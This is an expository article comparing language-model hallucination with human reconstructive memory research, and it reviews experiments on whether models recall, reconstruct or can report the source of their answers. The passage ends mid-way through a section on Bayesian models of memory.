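# Verbatim recall and gist reconstruction in language models, and whether models can report which they used

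## What it means for a model to recall or to reconstruct

A large language model, the kind of text-producing program behind chatbots, can answer questions about people, books and events without consulting an outside source. It may repeat material from its training text, down to the exact wording or date, or it may supply details that merely fit the subject. Psychologists make a similar distinction in human memory between retrieving a stored detail and reconstructing a likely one from the general idea of what happened. Researchers now ask whether this comparison explains the details that models invent, and whether a model could tell users which kind of answer it gave.

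Suppose someone asks a chatbot, with web search off, for the full reference of a scientific paper. The reply has the right topic and first author, but the year is off by two and the page range is wrong, and every detail is given in the same even tone. A reader who checks the author's name and finds it correct will probably trust the page numbers more.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models for references to 931 papers. For one well-known 2012 paper, Google's Gemini 3 Flash got the title, authors, year and conference right but gave the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. Both ranges cover nine pages, and Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the model had retained the paper's length but not where it appeared in the volume. They may be right, but the reference alone can't confirm it. The wrong range ends on the page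 just before the correct one starts, so the model could have taken both numbers from the neighbouring paper or from a faulty listing, and it had web search available.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, and none of the three searched the web. One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", another "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", the last "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All of these would suit a theorist of machine learning. None is the real title, and the years (2002, 2005 and 2007) are wrong too. (How often each part of a reference goes wrong is a question for measurement, which *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) undertakes field by field.)

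### How an answer comes out of a model

During training, a program splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a high probability to whichever token comes next. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes what happens when a user later types a question. The question's tokens pass through the layers of the network, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "once upon a", "time" will likely get most of the probability. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the longer text goes back through the network.

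This loop draws on two stores of information, the weights and the context. Memory in the weights is what training has left in those numbers. The context is the text the model can read while answering, including the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. If the right paper is in its context, the model can copy the page range from it. Otherwise it has only the weights, and the program never opens a file to look something up.

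A model's weights can hold specific texts as well as generalities. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got back nearly the entire book. A text that long has to be in the weights in some form, because the model had no other source for it.

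Because each token is a draw from a distribution, even recall of this kind has a probability attached. The chance that a model produces one exact passage of fifty tokens, given the words before it, is a product of fifty factors:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all text before it})$$

If a model assigns 90% probability to each correct token in a 50-token passage, it reproduces the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so about 60% of the time. So to reproduce a long passage reliably, a model must put almost all its probability on the right token at nearly every step, which hardly ever happens with text outside its training data.

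At the other extreme, the weights favour no particular answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply was in the right format for a birthday, and a user who asked only once would have had no sign that another date was nearly as likely.

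### Verbatim recall, gist and reconstruction

The vocabulary for these two extremes comes from research on human memory. Fuzzy-trace theory, one of the main accounts of false memories, holds that people store two separate traces of an event. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example of a bank robbery, where the verbatim trace holds the detail that the robber's jacket was red and the gist trace holds the fact that someone robbed a bank. Verbatim traces fade faster. Once they are weak, according to *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), people rebuild the event from its gist and what they already know, and fill in details that fit. This background knowledge is called a schema, an organized idea of what a kind of thing is usually like. A schema for conference papers might include that they are eight or ten pages long and appear about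 a year after the work they build on.

Applied to models, gist is the general meaning or outline of something without its exact wording or details. A model reconstructs when it produces details from gist and general knowledge, and those details may be right or wrong. It recalls verbatim when it produces specific stored content, such as exact wording or a particular date, that it would not produce without training on that content.

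The last clause of that definition matters most, because an exact match with a real document does not establish recall. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The full sentence may well be in the training text, but John Doe is such a common placeholder that the model would probably produce the name anyway. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports cases where a model exactly completes passages that the researchers had filtered out of its training data. One is a running calendar ("Friday, December 19 Saturday, December 20"), which anyone could continue by counting.

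*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns the clause into a measurement. Train many models on random subsets of the data, some with a text $x$ and some without it, and compare how well they do on $x$:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big]$$

Here $A(S)$ is the model trained on subset $S$, and $M$ scores its predictions of $x$. A large difference means that the models had to be trained on $x$ itself to predict it well.

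The test is harder to apply to facts than to texts. One of the filtered passages in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text* is a list of American presidents, and the model correctly ends John Adams's term in 1801 and goes on to Jefferson. Removing one such list tells us little, because many other pages give the same dates. To test recall of the date, one would have to remove every statement of it, which is feasible with invented people in a small experiment but nearly impossible with presidents.

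A model can also fail to recall a fact that is stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but does not produce when asked. A model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked who played their first gig there. If it names another band of the period, that answer is a reconstruction, even though the fact is in the weights.

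(Readers who go to the literature on memorization will find "reconstruct" in other senses. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, apply it only to exact reproduction of text that repeats or counts upward, such as "Go Go Go". For Cooper and Grimmelmann it means getting a near-exact copy out of a model by any method at all.)

Recall and reconstruction are the ends of a range, and one sentence can contain both. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* printed a long passage from GPT-4 next to its own article on taxi licences, and Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce the pair. Hundreds of words match exactly, but GPT-4 has a city agency that oversees "medallions" instead of "cabs", and mayors who wanted to "fund key initiatives" instead of "fund priorities". These changes keep the sense, so the passage looks like recall with small patches of reconstruction,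 although a second version of the article in the training data would produce the same pattern.

### Confabulation

Psychologists use the term confabulation when someone reconstructs an event or fact incorrectly and presents it as a memory. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage, who correctly says that he is married with four children but thinks he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry is sincere, and he fills gaps in his memory with whatever is plausible given the rest of what he knows.

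For models, confabulation is false content presented as if remembered or known, with no intent to deceive. The term describes the output and doesn't imply that a model is sincere in the way Henry was. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* compares human and model confabulation at length, but it still places the human kind in a conscious system that fails in its own ways.

Two other definitions of confabulation nearly contradict each other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count an answer as a confabulation if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it may change when the model is sampled again. Their example is a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the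 word for confident errors that persist across every rephrasing and sampling setting they try. The sotorasib error is not a confabulation under this definition, because the right answer sometimes appears. Results about "confabulations" from these two groups therefore concern different sets of errors.

Philosophers also object that a confabulation need not be false. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues this directly, and Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, points out that the same unreliable process might happen to produce a true account. This is a good point about the process, and the simplest way to respect it is to classify answers separately by process and by truth, and to keep "confabulation" for the false cases.

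### Four kinds of answer

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | The text of *Harry Potter*, continued word for word | "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", repeated from many training pages |
| Reconstructed | "Sweden" as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, on the strength of her name | A fitting but invented title for a dissertation |

The Lindgren example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), which notes that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" correctly by relying on her Swedish-sounding name, without having stored anything about where she was born. The Great Wall example illustrates a type of error that Farquhar and colleagues distinguish from confabulation. In this type, the model is consistently wrong because it accurately recalls false training data.

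A fact-checker can tell which column an answer belongs in by looking it up, but the row is harder to determine because it depends on what happened inside the model. The table applies to single details, so in the imagined reference at the start, the author's name may belong in the top left cell and the page range in the bottom right.

Michaelian criticizes a similar table for human memory, taken from the philosopher Robins, that crosses accuracy with whether the person retained information from the event. One of his objections also applies to models. The table fails to distinguish someone who has forgotten an event, reads about it in a diary and repeats the entry from someone who makes a lucky guess, since both give an accurate account without having retained anything. A model's context is like the diary. An answer copied from a pasted document is neither recalled from the weights nor reconstructed,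 so a full account of where answers come from needs to include the context as a third possibility.

### Correctness, confidence and source

A user may want to know whether an answer is right, how sure the model is, or where the answer came from, and knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. A model can be very sure, and rightly so, that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden without recalling her birthplace. It can be just as sure of something it recalls about the Great Wall and be wrong. Recall can also go with low confidence. If a model puts 30% on someone's true birthday, where an even spread over the year would put about 0.3% on it, training has probably left a trace of that date, but the model will usually output a different one.

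A model's "confidence" can mean its tone or the probabilities it assigns, and the two can disagree. Kim and colleagues count any answer that does not explicitly express doubt as confident, whatever the probabilities behind it. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration does not measure whether the model recalled or reconstructed an answer, so a model could be perfectly calibrated and reconstruct everything.

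The source of an answer may be easier to identify from the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from that activity. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an answer came from the context or from the weights, whereas Farquhar and colleagues include one that predicts whether the answer is correct. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. An AUROC applies only to the two classes it was measured on, so a high value for separating right from wrong answers is no evidence that a probe can separate recalled from reconstructed ones.

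One can also ask the model for a source report, which is its statement of whether it recalled an answer, reconstructed it or read it in the context. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) shows why this differs from checking the answer against a document. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the document in its context states that fact or is irrelevant. The answer is correct in both cases, but its source can differ. The accuracy of source reports has to be tested experimentally.

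Two questions remain open. Does the psychology of reconstructive memory explain the details that models invent, by predicting which details go wrong and how, or does it only describe them well? And could researchers probe or train a model so that it reliably distinguishes what it recalled from what it reconstructed? To settle either question, experimenters need model answers whose origin they know independently, for instance because they wrote the training text themselves or trained a second model without that text.

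## Memory experiments on people, and the same tests given to models

Because psychologists choose what people study in memory experiments and can compare it line by line with what people report later, they know where the answers came from. The idea of reconstructive memory comes from experiments of this kind. Researchers have since given several of these experiments to language models, mostly with the study material in the model's context, which limits what we can learn about the weights from the results.

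### Retelling a story

The best-known material in memory experiments is "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale. A young man joins some warriors in a canoe, fights alongside them and is hit by an arrow, but feels no pain. He realizes that his companions are ghosts and goes home to tell the story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English participants read the tale twice and write it down about fifteen minutes later. He then had them write it down again whenever he could reach them, sometimes years afterwards.

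In *Remembering*, Bartlett (1932) prints one reader's retelling of a story, written twenty hours after reading it. The canoe has become a boat. In the original, one man stays behind because he is afraid of dying and his relatives don't know where he is; in the retelling, he refuses to go "on the ground of family ties". The ghosts, who fought alongside the hero in the original, are now the enemy, which probably made more sense to an English reader. The oddest detail, the black thing that comes out of the hero's mouth, survives almost word for word. Bartlett concluded that readers kept a general impression and a few striking details, and built the rest to fit what they already knew.

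Bartlett ran no statistics, and he retested people whenever he next met them. Several later partial replications failed, and some researchers concluded that nobody could repeat his result. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely, testing people after 15 minutes and one week, and after six months if they could still reach them. Over time, people forgot more of the story, and distortions made up a growing share of what they reported. At long delays, they also added statements that the story never contained. The effect is therefore real, but the share of distortions can rise because people forget accurate material, even if they invent no more than before.

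Bartlett also passed stories along chains of people, each retelling the previous person's version. This procedure is easily confused with having the same person recall a story several times. *Bartlett revisited* compares the two directly, using word lists. The number of studied words recalled stayed constant when the same person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell sharply along a chain. This matters for models because much of their training text retells other text. A model that repeats a garbled retelling exactly is recalling verbatim, even though the errors look like those Bartlett found.

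### Lost wording and added books

In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs measured how quickly people forget the wording of what they hear. She had 96 people listen to 24 recorded passages. After each passage they heard one sentence and judged whether it was identical to one in the passage or had been changed. If the original was "He sent a letter about it to Galileo", the changed sentence might alter the meaning ("Galileo sent him a letter about it") or only the form ("He sent Galileo a letter about it"). When the test came straight after the original sentence, people noticed both kinds of change. After another 80 syllables of the passage, roughly half a minute of speech, they were near chance at detecting changes of form but still good at detecting changes of meaning.

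Filling in missing details is different from forgetting the form of a sentence, and William Brewer and James Treyens (1981) came closer to testing it. They asked each participant to wait for about 35 seconds in what looked like a graduate student's office, then took them elsewhere and asked what had been in it. Nearly everyone remembered the desk and chair, but far fewer remembered an unexpected object such as the skull. Of the thirty people who wrote down what they recalled, nine listed books, which Brewer and Treyens had deliberately left out of the room.

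Those nine people may have felt they were remembering books, or they may have reasoned that an office has books and listed them. We can't tell which from the written list, and we can't tell from a chatbot's answer either. Psychologists needed a task that reliably produced such errors and let them ask people what each error felt like.

### Word lists with a missing word

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived a procedure that James Deese had used in 1959. Psychologists now call it the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. People hear a list of words, such as "bed, rest, awake", that are all associated with a word not on the list, called the lure, in this case "sleep". In an immediate recall test, people wrote down the lure 40% of the time with twelve-word lists, and the rate rose to 55% with fifteen-word lists and a wider set of themes.

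The second experiment also had a recognition test, in which people saw words one at a time and said whether each was old (on a list) or new. They then labelled each word they called old "remember" or "know". "Remember" meant that they could remember details of hearing the word, such as the word before it or what they had thought at the time. "Know" meant that they were sure the word had been on a list but remembered nothing about hearing it. For lists that people had not tried to recall before the test, they called 65% of the studied words and 72% of the lures old, and labelled 41% of the studied words and 38% of the lures "remember". For lists they had already recalled once, the "remember" figures rose to 57% for studied words and 58% for lures.

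Asking people whether they recollect hearing a word is about as close as psychology gets to a source report, and here it failed almost completely. The participants had no reason to lie and had heard the lists within the hour, yet they claimed to recollect hearing words that were not on them. Roediger and McDermott point out in *Tricks of memory* that the illusion also persists when people try to avoid it.

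The size of the effect depends heavily on the list. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all built the same way to produce false recall. Some lists led at least 60% of participants to recall the lure, while others were much less effective. A DRM rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which lists were used.

Miller and Wolford (1999) offered a different explanation of the errors. Suppose every test word feels familiar to some degree, and people answer "old" when that familiarity exceeds a threshold. People might often answer "old" to lures because lures feel very familiar, or because they notice that a word fits a theme and lower their threshold for it, reasoning that it was probably on the list. In the second case, the error lies in the decision, and the memory itself may be no different. The "remember" judgements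 count against this explanation, since a lowered threshold gives no obvious reason to report hearing a word, but they don't rule it out, because people could apply a loose standard to that judgement too.

### Two traces of the same event

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, explains these errors by how verbatim and gist traces interact. People form both at the same time, so the gist is not what remains after the verbatim trace fades. Either trace can support a correct "old" answer to a studied word. With a lure such as "sleep", the gist trace supports a false "old" answer because the word fits the gist of the list, while a good verbatim memory of the list lets a person reject it.

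If one leaves out pure guessing, the theory's equations for a recognition test come down to:

$$P(\text{accept studied word}) = V + (1-V)\,G_s \qquad\quad P(\text{accept lure}) = (1-R)\,G_l$$

$V$ is the chance that a person retrieves the verbatim trace of a studied word, and $R$ is the chance that verbatim memory lets them reject the lure. $G_s$ and $G_l$ are the chances that a studied word and a lure fit the gist well enough to be accepted. When verbatim memory is gone ($V = R = 0$), only the gist terms remain. People can then accept the lure more often than the studied words, because "sleep" fits the theme better than most of the words on the list. When verbatim memory is perfect ($R = 1$), people never accept a lure, however strong the gist. A test on which someone rejects every lure therefore can't measure that person's gist memory.

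Some of the support for the theory comes from results that would otherwise be surprising. Young children make fewer DRM errors than adults, which makes sense if they are worse at extracting the theme of a list. Patients with amnesia are less likely than healthy people to falsely recognize pictures that resemble ones they studied. This suggests that false recognition depends on having stored a gist, because if it were only guesswork due to weak memory, these patients should make more such errors.

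Delay should also affect the two traces differently. In *Are false memories more difficult to forget than accurate memories?*, Seamon, Luo and colleagues tested memory for DRM lists after delays of zero to two months. Earlier research had suggested that false recall lasts longer than accurate recall, as it should if people recall lures from gist and studied words partly from verbatim traces. But recognition tests had given inconsistent results, so the evidence that gist lasts longer than detail is stronger for free recall than for yes-or-no recognition.

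### Working out where a memory came from

Fuzzy-trace theory explains why "sleep" comes to mind, but it does not alone explain why people believe they heard it. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued in *Source Monitoring* (1993) that memories carry no label of origin, so people infer a memory's source from its qualities. Memories of perceived events usually have more sensory detail and a clearer place and time, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the mental effort that produced them. The judgement is usually quick and automatic, but sometimes people reason it through more slowly ("it can't have been Tuesday, I was in Leeds"). Either way, they make mistakes when a memory has the qualities typical of a different source, as a vividly imagined scene does. Schacter (1999) calls these errors misattribution.

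Reality monitoring is Johnson and colleagues' term for telling perceived events from imagined ones. Researchers have since run a reality monitoring experiment on language models too.

On this account, people could in principle tell recall from reconstruction as long as the two differ in quality, and they do differ a little even in the DRM task. Mara Mather, Linda Henkel and Johnson (1997) had people rate their memories in detail and found that they reported less memory of the word's sound for lures than for studied words. The specific questions revealed a difference that the "remember" judgement had missed. The same caution probably applies to models, because a model's failure to report its source on one broad question doesn't show that there was no difference to report.

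Source monitoring theory applies only partly to language models. A model has no sensory details to draw on, and it normally has no record of when or where it learned a fact in training. But its internal signals might differ between recalled and reconstructed answers, and it might learn to infer the source from them. This would count as source monitoring as Johnson and colleagues describe it, because their account doesn't require direct access to the process that produced the answer.

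### Misremembering, confabulation and John Dean

In *Misremembering* (2016), the philosopher Sarah Robins defines confabulation more narrowly than most psychologists do. She points out that the DRM error depends on successful memory, since a person who had retained nothing from the list would have no reason to say "sleep" rather than "piano". She calls the DRM error misremembering because it draws on a retained trace of the event that the person gets wrong. She reserves "confabulation" for errors that draw on no such trace.

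By this standard, the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai look like confabulation, while Gemini 3 Flash's wrong page range may be misremembering. But if a second model trained without the paper gave the same wrong range just as often, the error would not come from a trace of the paper.

John Dean's testimony about President Nixon is a famous case of human memory that doesn't fit either category well. In June 1973, Dean, the White House counsel, gave the Senate a 245-page statement that described his meetings with Nixon in such detail that reporters compared him to a tape recorder. Neither the reporters nor the senators knew yet that Nixon had recorded the meetings. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compared the testimony with transcripts of two of the meetings.

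Almost nothing Dean reported about the meeting of 15 September 1972 was accurate. Nixon did not open with the compliments Dean attributed to him, and Dean did not make the modest replies he described. Dean often got even the gist of that conversation wrong. He did much better on the meeting of 21 March 1973, particularly on the part where he delivered a prepared report. He was right throughout about whether Nixon knew of the cover-up, which was the question that mattered to the Senate.

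Neisser argued that Dean had retained what a series of meetings had in common and then presented it as one conversation on a particular day. His errors drew on real traces, but mostly of other events, so they were neither misremembering, which needs a trace of the event itself, nor invention. Dean was one man with an interest in how he came across, so his case can't show how common such errors are. But a model may well make errors in this way, since its training text contains thousands of papers, biographies and court cases that resemble the one a user asks about. A wrong detail could come from a similar paper or from what most such papers have in common, and these two sources of error need different tests.

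### How accurate people usually are

Psychologists designed the DRM task's materials to cause errors, and Brewer and Treyens removed the books on purpose, so these experiments don't show that people make up most of what they remember. *Misremembering Bartlett* argues that textbooks misrepresent Bartlett's view. He challenged the idea that remembering is mostly an accurate record, but he never claimed that it is always inaccurate, and his experiments wouldn't support that claim.

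Other studies using Bartlett's methods found similar results. When psychologists passed the urban legend of the vanishing hitchhiker along chains of five people, it survived better than "The War of the Ghosts", because a familiar kind of story leaves less to distort. People also recalled stories more accurately for a strict audience than for a lenient one, since the demand for accuracy made them more careful.

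How accurate memory appears depends on whether one measures how much of an event people can report or how much of their report is correct, a distinction made by Koriat and coauthors (2000). Nicholas Diamond, Michael Armson and Brian Levine (2020) measured both for real events that they could verify, after delays from days to years. People reported fewer details as time passed, but 93% to 95% of the details they did report were correct. Memory scientists surveyed by the researchers gave much lower estimates. When people can choose what to mention, they seem to leave out most of what they no longer remember.

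People can also remember exact wording for a long time if they learned it word for word. David Rubin (1977) asked students to write out texts such as the 23rd Psalm and Hamlet's soliloquy. They mostly wrote the opening verbatim and then stopped, with little paraphrase after that. In "lost in the mall" experiments, researchers try to implant a false memory by using a relative's supposed account to persuade adults that they once got lost as children. Psychologists who reexamined this research write in Scientific American that some participants may have believed the story without remembering it, or have remembered something real, and that implanting a memory is probably much harder than earlier studies suggested.

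The schema account should therefore predict errors only when the verbatim trace is weak and the person has to answer anyway. Chatbots are often in that position, since most users see a reference with the page numbers left blank as a failure.

### The word lists given to models

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, ran the DRM task on six open models, along with other tests of memory and executive function. The first message contained instructions and twelve word lists. Each of the next 168 messages presented a word, and the model had to answer whether it had been on any of the lists. The researchers varied the wording and layout of the prompt, and excluded models that reason at length before answering, to stay close to the fast responses that people give.

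*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports a similar test of GPT-4.1 that used eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists. The table gives the share of words that people or models wrongly called old.

| | Lures | Unrelated unstudied words |
|---|---|---|
| People (Roediger and McDermott, no recall beforehand) | 72% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
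| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible to the illusion, and the larger model in each of the three families did accept lures less often. The smallest Qwen model had the highest lure rate, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so it was bad at the task in general and did not show a human-like false memory. Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest lure effect, since it accepted one lure in five and no unrelated words.

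The paper describes the GPT-4.1 result as highly consistent with human behaviour, which seems too strong. The model accepted lures about twice as often as other unstudied words, but the eight lists have only one lure each, so its 11.4% acceptance rate is roughly one error per run. People accept most of the lures. The same paper reports that two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure. The larger model therefore made more errors than the smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern that de Langis and colleagues found. The effect of size is probably not settled, given so few lures and such different prompts.

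The materials are also a problem, because both teams took their lists from published research. The DRM lists appear in many papers and textbooks, along with the explanation that "sleep" is missing. A model that has stored this explanation could use it to reject the lure. New lists on previously unused themes would prevent this.

The most serious objection is that the model still has every word of the list in its context when the question comes, and its attention mechanism can look each one up. A person in a DRM experiment has to answer from memory, so the equivalent would be to let them keep the list in front of them. In the equations above, this puts $R$ close to 1, so acceptance of lures should be near zero whether the model's gist memory is strong, weak or absent. The low rates in the table are therefore what one would expect from a system that can check the text, and they don't show that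 a model would reject lures if it had only its weights to rely on.

### When the context gets crowded

Models make mistakes even about material in their context if there is enough of it. The study of GPT-4.1 included an experiment with 980 invented pairs of objects and locations. Some objects had one location and others had as many as twenty. The model then had to judge the 980 original pairs and 980 false ones, which paired objects and locations from the list that had not appeared together.

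It hardly ever missed a real pair. It recognized 97.0% of them where each object had one location and 98.8% where each had twenty. But its acceptance of false pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. The experimenters also looked at the model's evidence for each answer, which they defined as

$$a(q) = \log\frac{P(\text{old}\mid q)}{P(\text{new}\mid q)}$$

The average for false pairs rose from about −4.7, which corresponds to a probability of "old" of around 1%, to about zero, where either answer is equally likely. The average for real pairs stayed well above zero and even rose. The model still recognized the real pairs but became worse at rejecting false combinations of familiar parts.

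Global matching theories of human memory predict this rise in false alarms. They hold that a test item's familiarity is the sum of its matches with everything in memory, so each real pair that shares a part with a false pair makes the false pair more familiar. People showed the same rise in two older experiments, although in one of them they also began to miss real pairs.

This is better evidence of a human-like error than the DRM result, and because the names were invented, training can't have helped. A false reference that joins a real author to a real journal might come about in a similar way, but this is only an analogy, because the experiment didn't depend on facts stored in the weights. The errors also rose from 12.7% of false pairs at the start of the test to 64.9% at the end, as the context grew longer, so some of them come from the amount of text.

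### Do models forget as people do?

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks ranged from repeating strings of digits to retelling a short story and finding routes on a map. People answered after the material disappeared from the screen, while the models still had it in context. Predictably, the models were close to perfect. All of them repeated strings of twenty digits without error, whereas people managed 6.88 digits on average.

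The researchers wanted models that forget like people, for instance to stand in for students in tests of teaching materials. Telling a model to imitate a person with limited memory helped little overall. Showing GPT-5.4 the results of five real participants made its scores more like people's on the same task but not on another memory task. The model seems to have imitated the examples rather than changed how it remembers.

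Another method let the model write at most four short notes about what it had read, then removed the material so that it had to answer from the notes alone. This brought its scores closer to people's on many tasks, but it still made different kinds of errors. When people got one digit of a string wrong, they got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time. Models with notes did so 94.1% of the time, mostly because they cut the string short. Models that were only told to forget did so 56.1% of the time, because they changed a digit or two in the middle and kept the rest.

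The method with notes is the most relevant part of the study for reconstruction. The model writes its own gist, loses the original, and answers from what is left, much as Bartlett's readers did. However, the detailed error analysis is of digits, which have no gist and no typical values to drift towards. The story task would suit the question better, but the researchers scored retellings by how close they were in meaning to the original, which can't distinguish lost details from invented ones. A simple extension would be to count the details a model adds when it retells a story from its notes. This would show how models fill gaps in a text summary, but memory in their weights may not work the same way.

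### Asking for verbatim or gist recall of fiction

In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) come closer to testing memory stored in the weights, because they used television shows, films and novels that were very likely in the models' training data. In their main task, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 read television dialogue without the speakers' names and had to identify the speakers. In one prompt, the researchers told the model to retrieve the names directly from memory and not to infer anything. In another, they told it to work from relationships, events and personality, and not to retrieve who had said the lines.

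The models did about as well with the verbatim prompt as with no special instruction, and about 10% worse with the gist prompt. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that models rely on verbatim memory by default. The result fits that conclusion, but it would look the same if the verbatim instruction had no effect and the gist instruction merely interfered with the task. Instructing a model not to retrieve something in a particular way doesn't necessarily prevent it from doing so, and the experiment didn't independently check which kind of memory the models used.

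In a stronger test, Jiang and Ferraro replaced the characters' names, for instance changing Sheldon to Jie Zhang. The models' accuracy on some tasks fell by as much as 45%. People did almost equally well with the original and the new names, so the passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. The models had clearly been using stored information about these particular works.

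It is harder to say whether this was verbatim memory, because a name cues both the verbatim and the gist trace. Someone who couldn't quote a line of the show might still know that Sheldon is pedantic and hates change, but that knowledge wouldn't help if the script called him Jie Zhang. The drop shows that performance depends on training, which the context studies can't show, but it doesn't separate memory for exact lines from general knowledge of the characters. Keeping the names and paraphrasing the dialogue could separate them. A model with only the gist should do nearly as well on the paraphrase, while one that depends on exact wording should do worse.

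None of these studies runs the DRM experiment on memory stored in a model's weights. That would mean training a model on new lists of associated words, then asking which words were on them without the lists in the context. Testing a second model without that training would show how often a model names the lure anyway. *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025) proposes a test for people and models that would move from short lists to long-term memory, but it has no results yet.

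### What the schema account predicts for the weights

The human experiments still give definite predictions about models, but these require a substitute for the passage of time, because a model's weights don't fade on their own. The closest equivalents of a weak verbatim trace are a fact that appeared only once or twice in training and one that later training has partly overwritten.

Models should then recall the gist of such a fact more reliably than its details. As papers become more obscure, a model should lose the page numbers and exact year before it loses the topic. But the question often gives away the gist. A model asked for "the paper on bird migration by Smith" can answer with something about birds without remembering the paper. A fair test would compare recall of a general point that the question doesn't reveal, such as whether the paper found an effect, with recall of a detail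 that is equally hard to guess. If models lost both at the same rate, or kept the details and lost the general point, this part of the account would be wrong.

Errors should also drift towards what is typical, as when the canoe became a boat. A wrong year should usually be closer than the right year to the years common for that kind of paper, and unusual facts should be distorted more than ordinary ones. A Bayesian formula expresses this as a weighted average of the memory trace and the expectation. But typical errors alone are weak evidence of a reconstructed memory, since a model that had never seen the paper would also guess a typical year. Errors that fall between the truth and the typical value are stronger evidence. If a paper dates from 1962, most papers in its field date from after 2010, and a model answers 1967, the model has probably retained something about that paper.

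The remaining prediction is that a model's confidence does not distinguish reconstructed details from recalled ones. People claimed to remember lures as often as words they had heard, so a model should state a reconstructed page number in the same tone as a recalled one. This human evidence is weaker than it looks, because Mather and colleagues did find a difference when they asked about the sound of the words. Researchers can also measure the probability a model gives each word of its answer, which they can't do with people in a DRM experiment. The prediction could hold for a model's tone but fail for its probabilities, so researchers need to test the two separately.

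## Mathematical accounts of why a compressed memory fills in details

Memories can drift towards the typical even when memory is working well. In 1991 the psychologist Janellen Huttenlocher and her colleagues proposed the category adjustment model, in which a person recalls a quantity by combining a noisy trace of it with knowledge of what such things are usually like. In one experiment, people saw a picture of a fish and later recalled its width, and their answers leaned towards the middle of the range for that kind of fish. *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory* explains this lean as the solution to an estimation problem. If the trace is off by a random amount, a person who wants to be as accurate as possible should not rely on the trace alone.

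### A weighted average

When the noise in the trace and the spread of the category both follow normal distributions, the best estimate is a weighted average. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, which applies the model to remembered colours, gives it in this form:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_m^2}\,m \;+\; \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_m^2}\,\mu_c$$

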